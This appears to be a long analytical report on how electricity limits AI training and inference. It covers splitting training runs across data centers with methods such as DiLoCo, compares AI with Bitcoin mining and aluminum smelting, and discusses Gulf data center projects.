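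The other 93% was easier to spread out. Companies can run separate experiments at separate sites, although some experiments are large themselves. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and the largest site it used, among those that Epoch AI tracks, was Microsoft's 321 MW Fairwater campus in Atlanta. Even if OpenAI had the whole campus, that was only 17% of its capacity. Anthropic's capacity was more concentrated, with New Carlisle's 626 MW making up about 45% of an estimated 1.4 GW. Epoch AI took the 1.4 GW figure mainly from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors.

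### Where training and inference are less different

Reinforcement learning makes training more like inference. The model spends much of its time writing attempts at problems, and because each attempt is independent, a developer can generate them at several smaller sites. Those sites send back small files containing the attempts and their scores, and receive updated parameters from time to time. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, an update is one terabyte, which takes 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection.

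Reinforcement learning also takes more chip time per operation than earlier stages of training. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach only 5 to 20% of their maximum arithmetic speed during reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35% in the earlier stages. Their appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1 to 10%. At the midpoints of the two main ranges, reinforcement learning needs twice as many chip-hours for the same number of operations. As developers do more of it, a larger part of each run could move to smaller sites. But the chips that update the model still have to work closely together, as do the chips used for the earlier training on text.

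Inference can also run out of power, because it grows with the number of paying users. Half of OpenAI's 1.9 GW is 0.95 GW, so its inference alone would have filled nineteen of the twenty pockets in the example by the end of 2025. OpenAI's total capacity had roughly tripled in each of the two previous years. At that rate, it would pass 50 GW by the end of 2028, which is more than half of the 90 GW that the IEA expects the world to add for AI by 2030, according to figures in Tom's Hardware. Such growth can't last long, however widely OpenAI spreads its inference.

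Inference can also use computing that belongs to other companies. The five leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Cloud companies run these developers' models for their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft may have used computing equal to up to a quarter of OpenAI's own capacity to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft customers.

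The need for fast replies only loosely limits where inference can run. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the round trip to a data center 2,000 kilometers away adds at least 20 milliseconds to each request. Few users would notice that delay in a 500-token answer, which takes five seconds to generate at 100 tokens a second. The delay matters more in spoken conversation and for AI agents that make many short requests in sequence, since 500 requests would add at least ten seconds. Companies need some capacity near their users for this work, but they can put most other inference anywhere on the same continent.

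Training has its own advantage in being easier to pause than inference. When the grid is short of power, a developer can save a run's progress and pause it for a few hours, while an inference customer waiting for an answer may go to a competitor. Pausing for 22 hours a year, as Ostrovsky's estimate of spare grid capacity implies, would lengthen a run by about 0.25%. A utility might therefore accept a large training site that agrees to pause, even if it would refuse a data center of the same size that needs constant power.

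### Larger models or wider use

Whether a power shortage slows training or inference first depends on whether large grid connections or electricity overall is scarce. If large connections are scarce but many small sites have spare power, the shortage limits the largest training runs first. A company can free a large site for training by moving inference elsewhere, but it can't combine small sites into a large one without changing how it trains. If electricity is short everywhere, the shortage probably limits inference and experiments first, because together they take most of the computing and a company that expects its next model to bring in more revenue has good reason to reserve its largest site for training it.

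In 2026, inference seems to have been more constrained than training. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, while the largest sites were still growing quickly. Chips were also scarce, so electricity may not have been the main cause.

Power could become a tighter limit on training than on inference between 2028 and 2030. The Wisconsin site could supply the 1 to 2 GW that EPRI forecast for the largest training runs of 2028. If the power capacity of the largest site grows only 1.5-fold a year after that, it will reach about 5 GW in mid-2030, or roughly 6 GW with cooling. That is enough for the low end of the 4 to 16 GW forecast for 2030 but far below the high end.

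Once training runs fill the largest site, they can grow only as fast as its computing capacity. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. If power grows 1.5-fold a year and chips become 40% more efficient each year, that growth would slow to 2.1-fold. Training for 10 to 20% longer each year would raise the growth in training computation to between 2.3- and 2.5-fold, still below the 4.2-fold yearly growth since 2018. To sustain 4.2-fold growth, developers would have to find larger sites than those now planned or split a run across several sites.

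## Splitting one training run across many sites

A developer that can't get enough power at one site could split the training of a single model across several. The largest possible run would then depend on the sites' combined power. Splitting a run doesn't increase the electricity supply, so it helps only where large grid connections are scarcer than power. The sites must also exchange updates quickly, or be able to train a good model while exchanging them less often.

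### What the sites have to exchange

The simplest way to split a run is data-parallel training, in which each site has its own copy of the model and processes part of each batch, as a group of chips does in an ordinary run. At every step, the sites average their gradients (the suggested changes to the parameters) over the network. The model learns the same as if one site had processed the whole batch, so the main drawback is the time the averaging takes.

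For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, the gradient is 2 terabytes (TB). The usual way to average gradients is to pass them around a ring of sites. With n sites, each one sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the gradient, which is nearly twice its size when n is large. That comes to about 4 TB, or 32 terabits. On a link that carries 10 terabits per second (Tbps), this takes

32 ÷ 10 = 3.2 seconds

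Distance matters much less. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 km of fiber, so even two laps of a ring that long would add less than 50 milliseconds of delay.

Whether 3.2 seconds is a long time depends on how long the chips compute between exchanges. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) estimates 20 seconds per step for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. A larger cluster finishes each batch sooner. The 10 GW run in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025) would take 4.8 seconds per step. The table shows how much longer each step would take if the chips sat idle during the exchange, ignoring the travel time of light.

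| Link speed | One exchange | Added to a 20-second step | Added to a 4.8-second step | Added to a 4.8-second step, exchanging every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Tbps | 32 seconds | 160% | 667% | 6.7% |
| 10 Tbps | 3.2 seconds | 16% | 67% | 0.7% |
| 100 Tbps | 0.32 seconds | 1.6% | 6.7% | 0.07% |

The actual delay can be shorter, because a site can start sending the gradient for some layers while it is still computing the rest. In simulations of DeepSeek-V3 training by Charles and colleagues, a link of about 0.7 Tbps was enough to keep the chips busy 95% of the time.

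DeepSeek-V3 needs about twice as much bandwidth as Llama 3 405B, although it has only 1.7 times as many parameters. It consists of many specialized parts, called experts, and uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. This saves computation, but the sites still have to exchange gradients for all of them.

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model also create traffic that can't leave the site. According to NVIDIA, they sit on different chips and exchange data at every layer. NVIDIA's newest racks give each chip 1.8 TB per second for this exchange, but outside the rack each chip has only about 0.1 TB per second. Each site therefore needs enough chips to run the whole model by itself, and shares only the gradients with the other sites.

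### Exchanging updates less often

Sites with slower links can use DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, a method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DiLoCo*. Each site takes many ordinary training steps, called inner steps, on its own data without contacting the others. The copies of the model drift apart, and an outer update then brings them back together:

average change = mean over all sites of (shared model at the start − site's model now)

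new shared model = outer optimizer(shared model at the start, average change)

The outer optimizer treats the average change like a gradient. It also adds momentum, so each update moves partly in the direction of earlier ones. Every site then replaces its copy with the new shared model and starts again.

With 100 inner steps, the 3.2-second exchange adds an average of 0.032 seconds per step. A developer could instead accept the original delay and use a 100-gigabit link in place of a 10-terabit one. The bandwidth saving is smaller if the chips must be busy nearly all the time. In the DeepSeek-V3 simulations, 100 inner steps cut the required bandwidth 75-fold when chips computed half the time, but less than tenfold when they computed 95% of the time. This is probably because ordinary training can overlap much of its communication with computation, while basic DiLoCo makes every site wait for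 the outer update.

In the original experiments, DiLoCo matched ordinary training with eight groups of chips and 500 times less communication, but the models were small. Charles and colleagues tested larger ones, with an outer update every 30 steps. The table compares DiLoCo's loss (its prediction error on new text) with that of ordinary data-parallel training. A negative number means DiLoCo did better.

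| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | no result |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | no result |

Reducing loss by even these small amounts takes a lot of computation. On the curve the researchers fitted to ordinary training, a 0.3% higher loss corresponds to about 6% less computation, and a 1.1% higher loss to about 20% less. At 2.4 billion parameters, eight sites would therefore do the useful work of a little over six.

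The researchers predicted that DiLoCo would keep improving relative to ordinary training as models grew, and with two copies of the model it did. With four copies, their fitted curves implied that DiLoCo would beat ordinary training by about 0.3% at 10 billion parameters, but it did 0.3% worse. They chose the settings for the 10-billion-parameter runs by extrapolation, so careful tuning might close the gap. Still, the four-copy result is a good reason not to assume that the trend continues to a trillion parameters.

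### Training without waiting for every site

In basic DiLoCo, a slow or broken site delays the outer update for all the others. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 paper, proposes letting the copies of the model agree only approximately, so that late messages do less harm. Its experiments stop at around a billion parameters.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, April 2026) lets each site train at its own speed while a central program merges the results. It divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at every step, which spreads the traffic evenly. The central program waits briefly for late sites, then merges whatever has arrived, giving more weight to sites that have processed more data.

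For a model with 5 billion parameters, training steps that take one second, and eight data centers, the researchers calculate that this method needs a link of 0.84 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, compared with 198 gigabits per second for ordinary training. Part of the saving comes from sending each number in 4 bits instead of 16. In a test, this raised the loss by 0.09%, while using 2 bits raised it by 32%.

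If the bandwidth required rises in proportion to model size and falls in proportion to step length, a trillion-parameter model with 20-second steps would need about 8 gigabits per second, compared with 2 terabits per second for ordinary training. At 8 gigabits per second, bandwidth would be a minor problem, and the main question would be how well the resulting model performs.

So far, models trained this way perform about as well as those trained ordinarily. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training. At 9 billion parameters, the scores were 68.0% and 67.8%, respectively. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a blog post on the same work, Douillard (2026) reports that the team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with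 conventional methods. The technical paper calls that comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large run would reserve much more bandwidth.

These experiments are far below frontier scale. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the 5-billion-parameter model took about 3e22 FLOP. Epoch AI's figures imply roughly 17,000 times as much, about 5e26 FLOP, for Grok 4, the largest run Epoch knew of in October 2025. Google may have run larger tests without publishing them. But *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (July 2026) argues that by communicating less, DiLoCo combines the sites' work less well.

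Independent groups have trained larger models over the public internet. According to Import AI (2025), the startup Prime Intellect began training a 32-billion-parameter model in April 2025 with 18 contributors in America, Australia and northern Europe. Douillard, Rush and colleagues cite a 2026 project with a 72-billion-parameter model. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI treats such projects separately from linked gigawatt sites, because a large company can build its own fast network.

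### Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW run

With a fast enough network, a company wouldn't need DiLoCo. Epoch AI's 10 GW design uses ordinary data-parallel training, which avoids any loss of quality. It connects 23 sites with a 4,800 km ring of fiber, though the article's subtitle mentions a dozen. Each site is beside a gas power plant in the eastern United States that has 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity.

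The sites would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia chips, enough for a run of 5e28 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. It assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, because larger ones would bring little benefit. The run would then take 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.

The gradient for this model is 144 TB, or about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 1,000 terabits). Traffic goes around the ring in both directions at once, so each direction has to carry only about one gradient's worth of data. At 6 petabits per second, an exchange takes

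1.15 ÷ 6 + 0.024 ≈ 0.22 seconds

The exchange takes less than 5% of the step time, so the 100-day run would take at most five extra days. The result depends on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. If the largest useful batch were half of what Epoch AI assumes, each step would take 2.4 seconds and the exchange would add about 9%, unless the company bought more bandwidth.

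Epoch AI puts the cost of the network at $410 million, with $290 million for fiber and $120 million for switches. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the racks of chips another $150 billion.

The network estimate is probably too low because its list of costs omits the optical transceivers that send and receive the light. At 800 gigabits per channel, each of the 23 links needs 7,500 channels. Each channel needs a transceiver at both ends, for a total of 345,000. Every $1,000 in the price of a transceiver would add $345 million to the estimate. Patel claimed in 2024 that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers, according to Windows Central's *A researcher claims Microsoft and OpenAI may have cracked multi-datacenter distributed training*. Those deals may cover much more than training, but even $10 billion would be about 4% of the cost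 of the buildings and racks.

The power supply is a weaker part of the design. Many of the plants have spare capacity because they run mainly when demand peaks, and the grid would still need them at those times. The data centers would have to cut their use during peaks or find other power. Air permits may also limit how many hours some of the plants can run. Epoch AI acknowledges that these particular plants probably couldn't provide so much power and uses them only to show roughly where it might be available.

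Epoch AI concludes that splitting a run across sites is feasible but that developers will probably build multi-gigawatt sites first. One large site is simpler to run, needs permits from fewer authorities and leaves developers free to adopt future training methods that require more communication. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer several linked sites for clusters above 10 GW, because the local grid would be a serious obstacle to powering one site of that size. Even the highest-capacity US transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances.

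### What Google and Microsoft have disclosed

Google has already trained frontier models across more than one data center. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that the company trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, at multiple sites, but he didn't say how many. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports ordinary data-parallel training on several groups of 8,960 chips each in multiple data centers.

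Neither source gives the distance between the data centers. Epoch AI guesses that the Gemini 2.5 run used two to four neighboring buildings and drew 20 to 200 MW. If so, the run shows that Google can coordinate training across separate buildings, but not that it has overcome a regional power shortage. Google's newer Virgo network also treats a whole campus as one system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*.

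OpenAI used many sites to train GPT-4.5, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). In the clearest long-distance example, a test in May 2025, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model using two data centers 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI.

Microsoft has made the most ambitious claim. In its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes a training run with "a network of sites supporting that one job". In November 2025 Microsoft linked its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire. TechInformed reports that the company had added 120,000 miles of fiber in a year.

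Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) suggests that its sites may divide up training work rather than jointly run one synchronized job. It describes training as a collection of different tasks, including reinforcement learning and producing synthetic data, and says the network can assign these tasks to different sites. For example, a site in Atlanta could generate data for a model being trained in Wisconsin without the two exchanging gradients at every step. This would free power at the main site, but it wouldn't let the two sites act as one larger cluster for the most communication-heavy part of training.

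### Failures, slow sites and larger batches

In ordinary data-parallel training, one broken chip can stop every site. During the Gemini 2.5 run, hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. Google's software continued without the affected group of chips, so each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more.

That wastes more time on a much larger cluster. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, so that one fails about every 26 seconds. Even with software like Gemini's, ordinary training did useful work only 58% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups of chips reached 88%, because a failure in one group didn't stop the others. Douillard's blog post compares the 88% with 27%, but the 27% is for training that can't continue without the failed chips, so 58% is a fairer comparison. The researchers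 chose a high failure rate, so a real cluster might lose less time.

Decoupled DiLoCo also reduces the damage from failures within a single site, so developers might adopt it first for single-site training. They would then need to make fewer changes to how they train if they later added a distant site.

The method also works when sites run at different speeds. In a test that mixed two generations of Google's chips, the system did useful work 84% of the time when it waited for the slowest group. Waiting only briefly raised this to 100%, with similar benchmark scores. Merging updates without waiting kept the chips just as busy, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6% to 25.7%.

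Some sites may have spare power for only part of the day. The researchers simulated this by training a 2-billion-parameter model on four groups of chips and periodically doubling the number to eight. With Decoupled DiLoCo, training took 25% less time than with four groups alone. Ordinary training took 2% longer, because bringing the extra chips up to date and exchanging gradients with them took more time than they saved. A developer could therefore use power that is available only at night, although leaving chips idle all day is expensive.

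DiLoCo also appears to work well with larger batches, which require fewer exchanges. Charles and colleagues fitted curves in which the best batch size roughly doubles when the number of copies goes from one to eight. Larger batches would let developers use more chips at once, which also helps with the latency limit that Epoch AI calculated in 2024.

For the next few years, building larger sites will probably add more power to a training run than linking sites together. Microsoft's Wisconsin site is due to reach 2,263 MW in May 2028, and linking it with Atlanta at its late-2025 size of 321 MW would add only 14%. Linking helps more when a company has several sites of similar size. If the largest site reaches about 6 GW in 2030, including cooling, two sites of that size could power a 12 GW run. That is in the upper half of EPRI's forecast of 4 to 16 GW, but a single company would need access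 to both sites.

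## How Bitcoin mining and aluminum smelting moved to cheap power

A company that can't get enough electricity where it is can also move. Aluminum smelters and Bitcoin miners spend much of their money on power, and both industries moved when power became too expensive or a government cut them off. If AI developers can do the same, a power shortage in Virginia or Texas would change where they build but might not limit how much they build.

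### Aluminum

Smelters make aluminum by passing a strong current through alumina, a powder refined from ore, dissolved in molten salt. Each tonne of aluminum takes 12 to 15 MWh, according to SMM's *Indonesia's Aluminum Industry Expansion Hinges on Reliable Electricity Supply* (2026). AlCircle's *How is electricity reshaping the future of aluminium smelters* puts electricity at 30 to 50% of the cost of smelting. A smelter needs a 10- to 20-year power contract at $30 to $40 per MWh to compete, according to *Grid Power, Industrial Might* (2025), a fact sheet from the US energy policy group SAFE.

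Alcoa began smelting aluminum at Massena, New York, in 1903 because dams on the St. Lawrence River supplied cheap hydropower. By 1980 the United States had 33 smelters. Home (2025) counted six, two of them idle, in *US aluminum smelters vie with big tech for scarce power*. Annual output had fallen from 3.7 million tonnes in 2000 to about 700,000.

In 2001, a heat wave and a lack of snowmelt made electricity scarce in the western states. Aluminum smelters in the Pacific Northwest had fixed-price contracts for cheap hydropower and could earn more by selling that power back than by making metal. Most of the region's capacity, about 43% of the US total, shut down, according to the Department of Energy (2013).

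Companies built new smelters where power was cheaper. Iceland's first opened in 1969, using hydropower, and Bahrain's in 1971, using natural gas. In the 2010s Chinese companies expanded in Xinjiang, which has cheap coal, and later in Yunnan, which has hydropower. By 2021 China made 58% of the world's aluminum, the Middle East 9% and North America 6%, based on tonnages in Fastmarkets' *Why history provides a cautionary tale for aluminium*. Canadian smelters using hydropower made most of North America's share. Iceland made a little over 1% of the world total. The most recent expansion is in Indonesia, where the aluminum industry used about 1 GW in 2024 and 3.5 GW in 2026, according to SMM.

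Aluminum smelting took decades to move to cheap power because companies rarely move a smelter; they close it when power becomes too expensive and build the next one elsewhere. Century Aluminum's smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, bought its power on the spot market, where yearly average prices ranged from $29 to $58 per MWh between 2018 and 2021 (Steel Market Update, 2022). In June 2022 the price passed $200 per MWh. Century was selling aluminum at $3,062 a tonne (Century Aluminum, 2022), so electricity alone would have cost at least 78 to 98% of the smelter's sales revenue. The company announced the shutdown that month.

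### Bitcoin

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central operator. Computers called miners compete to add each new block of transactions to a shared record. A miner combines the block's data with a trial number and runs the result through a formula to produce a hash, a number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. It repeats this with new trial numbers until a hash falls below a target. The first miner to succeed earns new bitcoins.

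Each guess in Bitcoin mining is independent of the others, so the machines don't have to exchange results and a miner needs only a basic internet connection. A slow connection reduces earnings slightly, because the network may accept a rival's block first. The reward is the same everywhere, so miners look for cheap electricity.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of the hashrate, the number of hashes that all miners compute per second. The table combines figures from the Centre's *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* and *Bitcoin mining* (2022), and from Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021).

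| Share of hashrate | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | about 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | about 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | no figure | 6.8% | 11% | 4.7% |

China banned Bitcoin mining in June 2021, when its share of global hashrate had already been falling for well over a year. Global hashrate reached its low on June 27 and had almost fully recovered by December 21, so the industry replaced almost all of the lost capacity in just under six months.

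Not all of that was relocation. China's reported share jumped from zero to 22% in September, too fast for miners to have built new hidden sites. Cambridge's researchers think many miners had kept running and used foreign proxy servers to hide their location. If so, some of the mining that other countries appeared to gain in August never left China. Some of the recovery presumably also came from new machines.

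Newcomers can use up a country's spare power, as Bitcoin miners did in Kazakhstan. Repeated outages in late 2021 forced miners there to stop temporarily, and the government then raised their taxes and began closing unregistered mines.

### The three industries compared

The Bitcoin figures in the table below are a rough calculation for January 2022, when the network computed about 188 million trillion hashes a second and paid out about 900 new bitcoins a day. At an assumed price of $40,000, those were worth $36 million. If every machine used 34 joules per trillion hashes, as a good one did then, the network would have drawn 6.4 GW:

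$36 million ÷ (6,400 MW × 24 hours) ≈ $235 per MWh

Machines half as efficient would have earned half as much. The table's cost figures assume a 3.25-kilowatt machine that is priced at $2,000 to $8,000, lasts four years and runs on power at $50 per MWh.

SMM's *Can EGA buck the closure trend?* describes the $4 billion smelter that Emirates Global Aluminium plans to build in Oklahoma. The aluminum equipment figure assumes that this smelter will use 11 TWh a year, which is SAFE's figure for one smelter. The AI figures are the ones used earlier for a rented gigawatt.

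| | Aluminum | Bitcoin | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity as a share of cost | 30–50% | 40–75% | 5–7% |
| Sales per MWh | $200–255 | $120–235 | $900–1,200 in rent |
| Cost of equipment per MW | about $3 million | $0.6–2.5 million | about $50 million, with the building |
| Need for fast networks | almost none | low | very high within a site, moderate for serving users |
| Sensitivity to theft | low | moderate: machines are easy to resell | high: expensive chips, and model weights that a thief could copy |

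Model weights are the file of learned parameters, which lets whoever holds it run the model.

SAFE estimates that a new US smelter needs power at about $40 per MWh, while a data center can still operate at about $115, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in ifeng's *美国铝厂关闭后改挖比特币建数据中心* (2026). The extra $75 per MWh would add $900 to $1,125 to the cost of a tonne of aluminum, about a third of Century's 2022 selling price. For a gigawatt of AI computing, it would add about $0.8 billion a year, or 6 to 9% of its rent.

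Smelters and miners move to get cheap power. AI developers can pay more, so they are more likely to move to places where power is available soon. If that is right, they should be taking over existing grid connections, and cheap power alone shouldn't draw them to remote places.

### China's western data centers

In early 2022, China tried to move computing toward cheap power with a program called Eastern Data, Western Computing. According to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Energy, infrastructure, and America's hidden arms race with China*, most of the country's AI users live in the east, while the western provinces have abundant energy and a cooler climate, so data centers there need less cooling.

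The program got data centers built, but demand didn't keep up. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Chinese data centers had a glut of capacity, with utilization estimated at 20 to 30%. That estimate isn't specific to the western provinces, so it doesn't show that distance from customers was the cause. Utilization may also be low because local governments backed many projects without securing customers and because Chinese companies are short of the best chips. Still, the low utilization is consistent with the prediction that cheap electricity alone won't attract much AI computing.

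### Mines and smelters that became AI sites

Bitcoin miners in the United States are now renting their sites to AI companies. The table lists five recent deals. The figures come from the landlords, as reported in TeraWulf (2026), Money Morning's *A Bitcoin Miner Just Locked a $9.1 Billion AI Lease* (2026), Crypto Valley Journal's *CleanSpark secures USD 6.6 billion AI data center lease*, CNA's *Hut 8 signs $9.8 billion AI data center lease* and Coin Insider's *Hut 8 Signs $7.2 Billion AI Data Center Lease*.

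| Landlord and site | Capacity | Contract | Yearly rent per MW | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf, Hawesville, Kentucky | 401 MW | $19 billion, 20 years | $2.4 million | from the second half of 2027 |
| Riot, Rockdale, Texas | 191 MW | $9.1 billion, 20 years | $2.4 million | half by December 2027 |
| CleanSpark, Sandersville, Georgia | 175 MW | $6.6 billion, 20 years | $1.9 million | from late 2027 |
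| Hut 8, Beacon Point, Texas | 704 MW | $19.6 billion, 15 years | $1.9 million | second phase from spring 2028 |
| Hut 8, site not named | about 200 MW of grid power | $7.2 billion, 18 years | $2.0 million | construction due to finish by mid-2027 |

Anthropic is the tenant at Hawesville, and press reports name it as Riot's tenant too.

CleanSpark's rent works out at about $215 for each MWh the tenant could use, before the tenant pays for electricity and other running costs. An efficient miner in the 2022 example earned slightly more than that in revenue per MWh. The project will cost CleanSpark $10 to $12 million per MW, which the rent would repay in five to six and a half years, before interest. Hut 8 is willing to pay up to $460.7 million to end mining arrangements at four sites, and has given its mining subsidiary 45 days to remove the machines from about 200 MW of capacity.

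Hawesville allows a more direct comparison because a smelter and an AI data center were alternative uses for the same power lines. Century first discussed restarting the smelter, and the site was sold to a data center developer only after those talks failed, according to WKU Public Radio's *Data center developer purchases former western Kentucky aluminum smelter* (2026). TeraWulf bought the site for $200 million in February 2026. The company will reuse lines that can carry 482 MW, though in August state regulators still had to approve the power contract.

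TeraWulf told Kentucky officials that a 3% tax on its electricity would raise about $7 million a year. That implies an annual power bill of about $230 million, or $55 per MWh at full load, which is well above what SAFE says a smelter can afford. The data center can easily afford that price because its other costs are much larger. Anthropic's computing equipment will cost about $10 billion, or $2 billion a year over five years, and the lease averages $950 million a year. Electricity would therefore be about 7% of the total for equipment, lease and power, at the top of the range in the comparison table.

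The price was also low for what the site offers. TeraWulf paid $200 million, or about $0.4 million per MW of grid capacity. Carnegie estimates that opening a year late costs a data center more than $5 million per MW, so the site would be worth its price if it let TeraWulf open about a month sooner. It will probably save much more time than that, since a new grid connection can take years.

Massena, New York, has now attracted aluminum smelting, Bitcoin mining and data centers. Alcoa closed its eastern smelter there in 2014, a Bitcoin mine moved into part of it in 2018, and the mine's owner plans a 635 MW data center, of which existing equipment can supply up to 435 MW. But New York's governor announced a moratorium on data centers in July 2026, which froze the project even though it would run on hydropower, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *No Gas, All Hydro, Still Banned* (2026).

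According to Asianet Newsable's *AA Stock Rises Overnight*, Alcoa agreed in October to sell part of the site for up to $315 million. It expects only $50 to $65 million at closing, which still depends on permits. A developer that uses an existing grid connection can skip the queue for a new one but still needs permission to build.

Converting smelter sites can speed up individual data center projects, but there are too few sites to supply the industry for long. Alcoa said in February 2026 that it hoped to sell ten closed or partly closed sites to data center companies, according to TradingPedia's *Alcoa Targets Data Center Buyers for Portfolio of Idle Sites* (2026). US smelters make about 3 million tonnes less aluminum a year than in 2000, which frees at most 4 to 5 GW. That is about a quarter of the AI capacity the world adds in a year, and other users have probably taken some of it already.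 The five leases in the table total 1.7 GW.

### Where the analogy fails

AI developers can't move as fast as Bitcoin miners did in 2021, because AI chips need an expensive building with powerful cooling, while mining machines can run in a simple shed. Even at Hawesville, where the power lines were already in place, the first computing capacity will come online at least 17 months after TeraWulf bought the site.

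The Bitcoin network also recovered quickly because it pays out roughly the same number of coins however many miners take part. When Chinese miners switched off, the remaining ones earned more per machine and had a reason to expand. AI companies have no such fixed reward to share. If a power shortage shuts down some of their chips, customers get less computing until someone builds more.

Smelters in the Pacific Northwest gave up their power in 2001 because it was worth more than the metal. An AI data center earns several times as much per MWh as a smelter, so it would rarely make that choice when electricity prices are high, and other industries would probably give up power first. Utilities can still require data centers to cut their use. Under the Hawesville contract, TeraWulf faces cuts before the local cooperative's rural customers in a grid emergency.

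The largest difference is that aluminum companies could build in almost any country with cheap power and a port, while AI developers also have to consider export controls on chips and the risk that someone will steal their model weights. Cheap power alone may therefore not bring them to the Gulf as it brought the smelters.

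## Building frontier data centers abroad and the security risks

The largest AI campus planned outside the United States is in Abu Dhabi. The presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) unveiled plans for the 5 GW campus in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the consortium building it. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE. The campus would run on nuclear, solar and gas power.

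None of it was running by late October 2026. In May, the UAE's ambassador to Washington said the first 200 MW would open "very soon" (Khaleej Times, *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official*, 2026). Five months later, G42 still expected that capacity to open before the end of the year (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, 2026).

Companies announced smaller projects elsewhere in 2025. Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, planned 1.9 GW by 2030, and xAI agreed to use a 500 MW site in Saudi Arabia. Google planned a campus of about 1 GW in Visakhapatnam, India. In Norway, Nscale and Aker planned a 230 MW site on hydropower near Narvik, with OpenAI as the intended first customer. Malaysia has many smaller data centers, mostly in the state of Johor, next to Singapore.

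### Whether power is the reason

The Carnegie Endowment modeled the value of a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries. It found that a typical large project in the UAE takes 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Emirati officials can tell state utilities to serve AI first. Over twelve years, the same data center would be worth 3.5% more in the UAE than in the United States.

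Carnegie attributes this 3.5% lead largely to speed, but by its own figures, speed accounts for only about a quarter of it. On a $10 billion data center, the lead is worth $350 million. A year's delay costs $550 million, so a two-month head start is worth roughly $90 million. Lower taxes and other costs presumably explain most of the rest.

Stargate UAE hasn't been especially fast either. By late October, it still hadn't opened after 17 months, while OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, took 13 to 16 months to start running, and Amazon's New Carlisle site had nearly 500 MW online within 18 months.

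Electricity in the Gulf isn't particularly cheap. Before the war with Iran, industrial users there paid about $110 per MWh, according to The Next Web. That is less than half the price in parts of Europe but nearly twice the $60 that a large American buyer might pay. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) cites Amelia Michael, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who observes that the UAE also has a difficult climate and few local workers.

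Epoch AI suggests that companies plan data centers in the Gulf partly to attract investors from the region. The sovereign wealth funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold over $5 trillion, and Gulf investments in AI have reportedly reached $300 billion. Another reason is access to customers. The ambassador said the Abu Dhabi campus could serve roughly half the world's population, and G42 wants to export AI services.

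Power could become a stronger reason to build abroad if building in the United States gets slower. One more year of delay would drop the country from second to fifth in Carnegie's ranking, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Such a delay is now plausible, since the number of data center moratoria across the country has passed 500, according to Tom's Hardware reporting cited in The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026).

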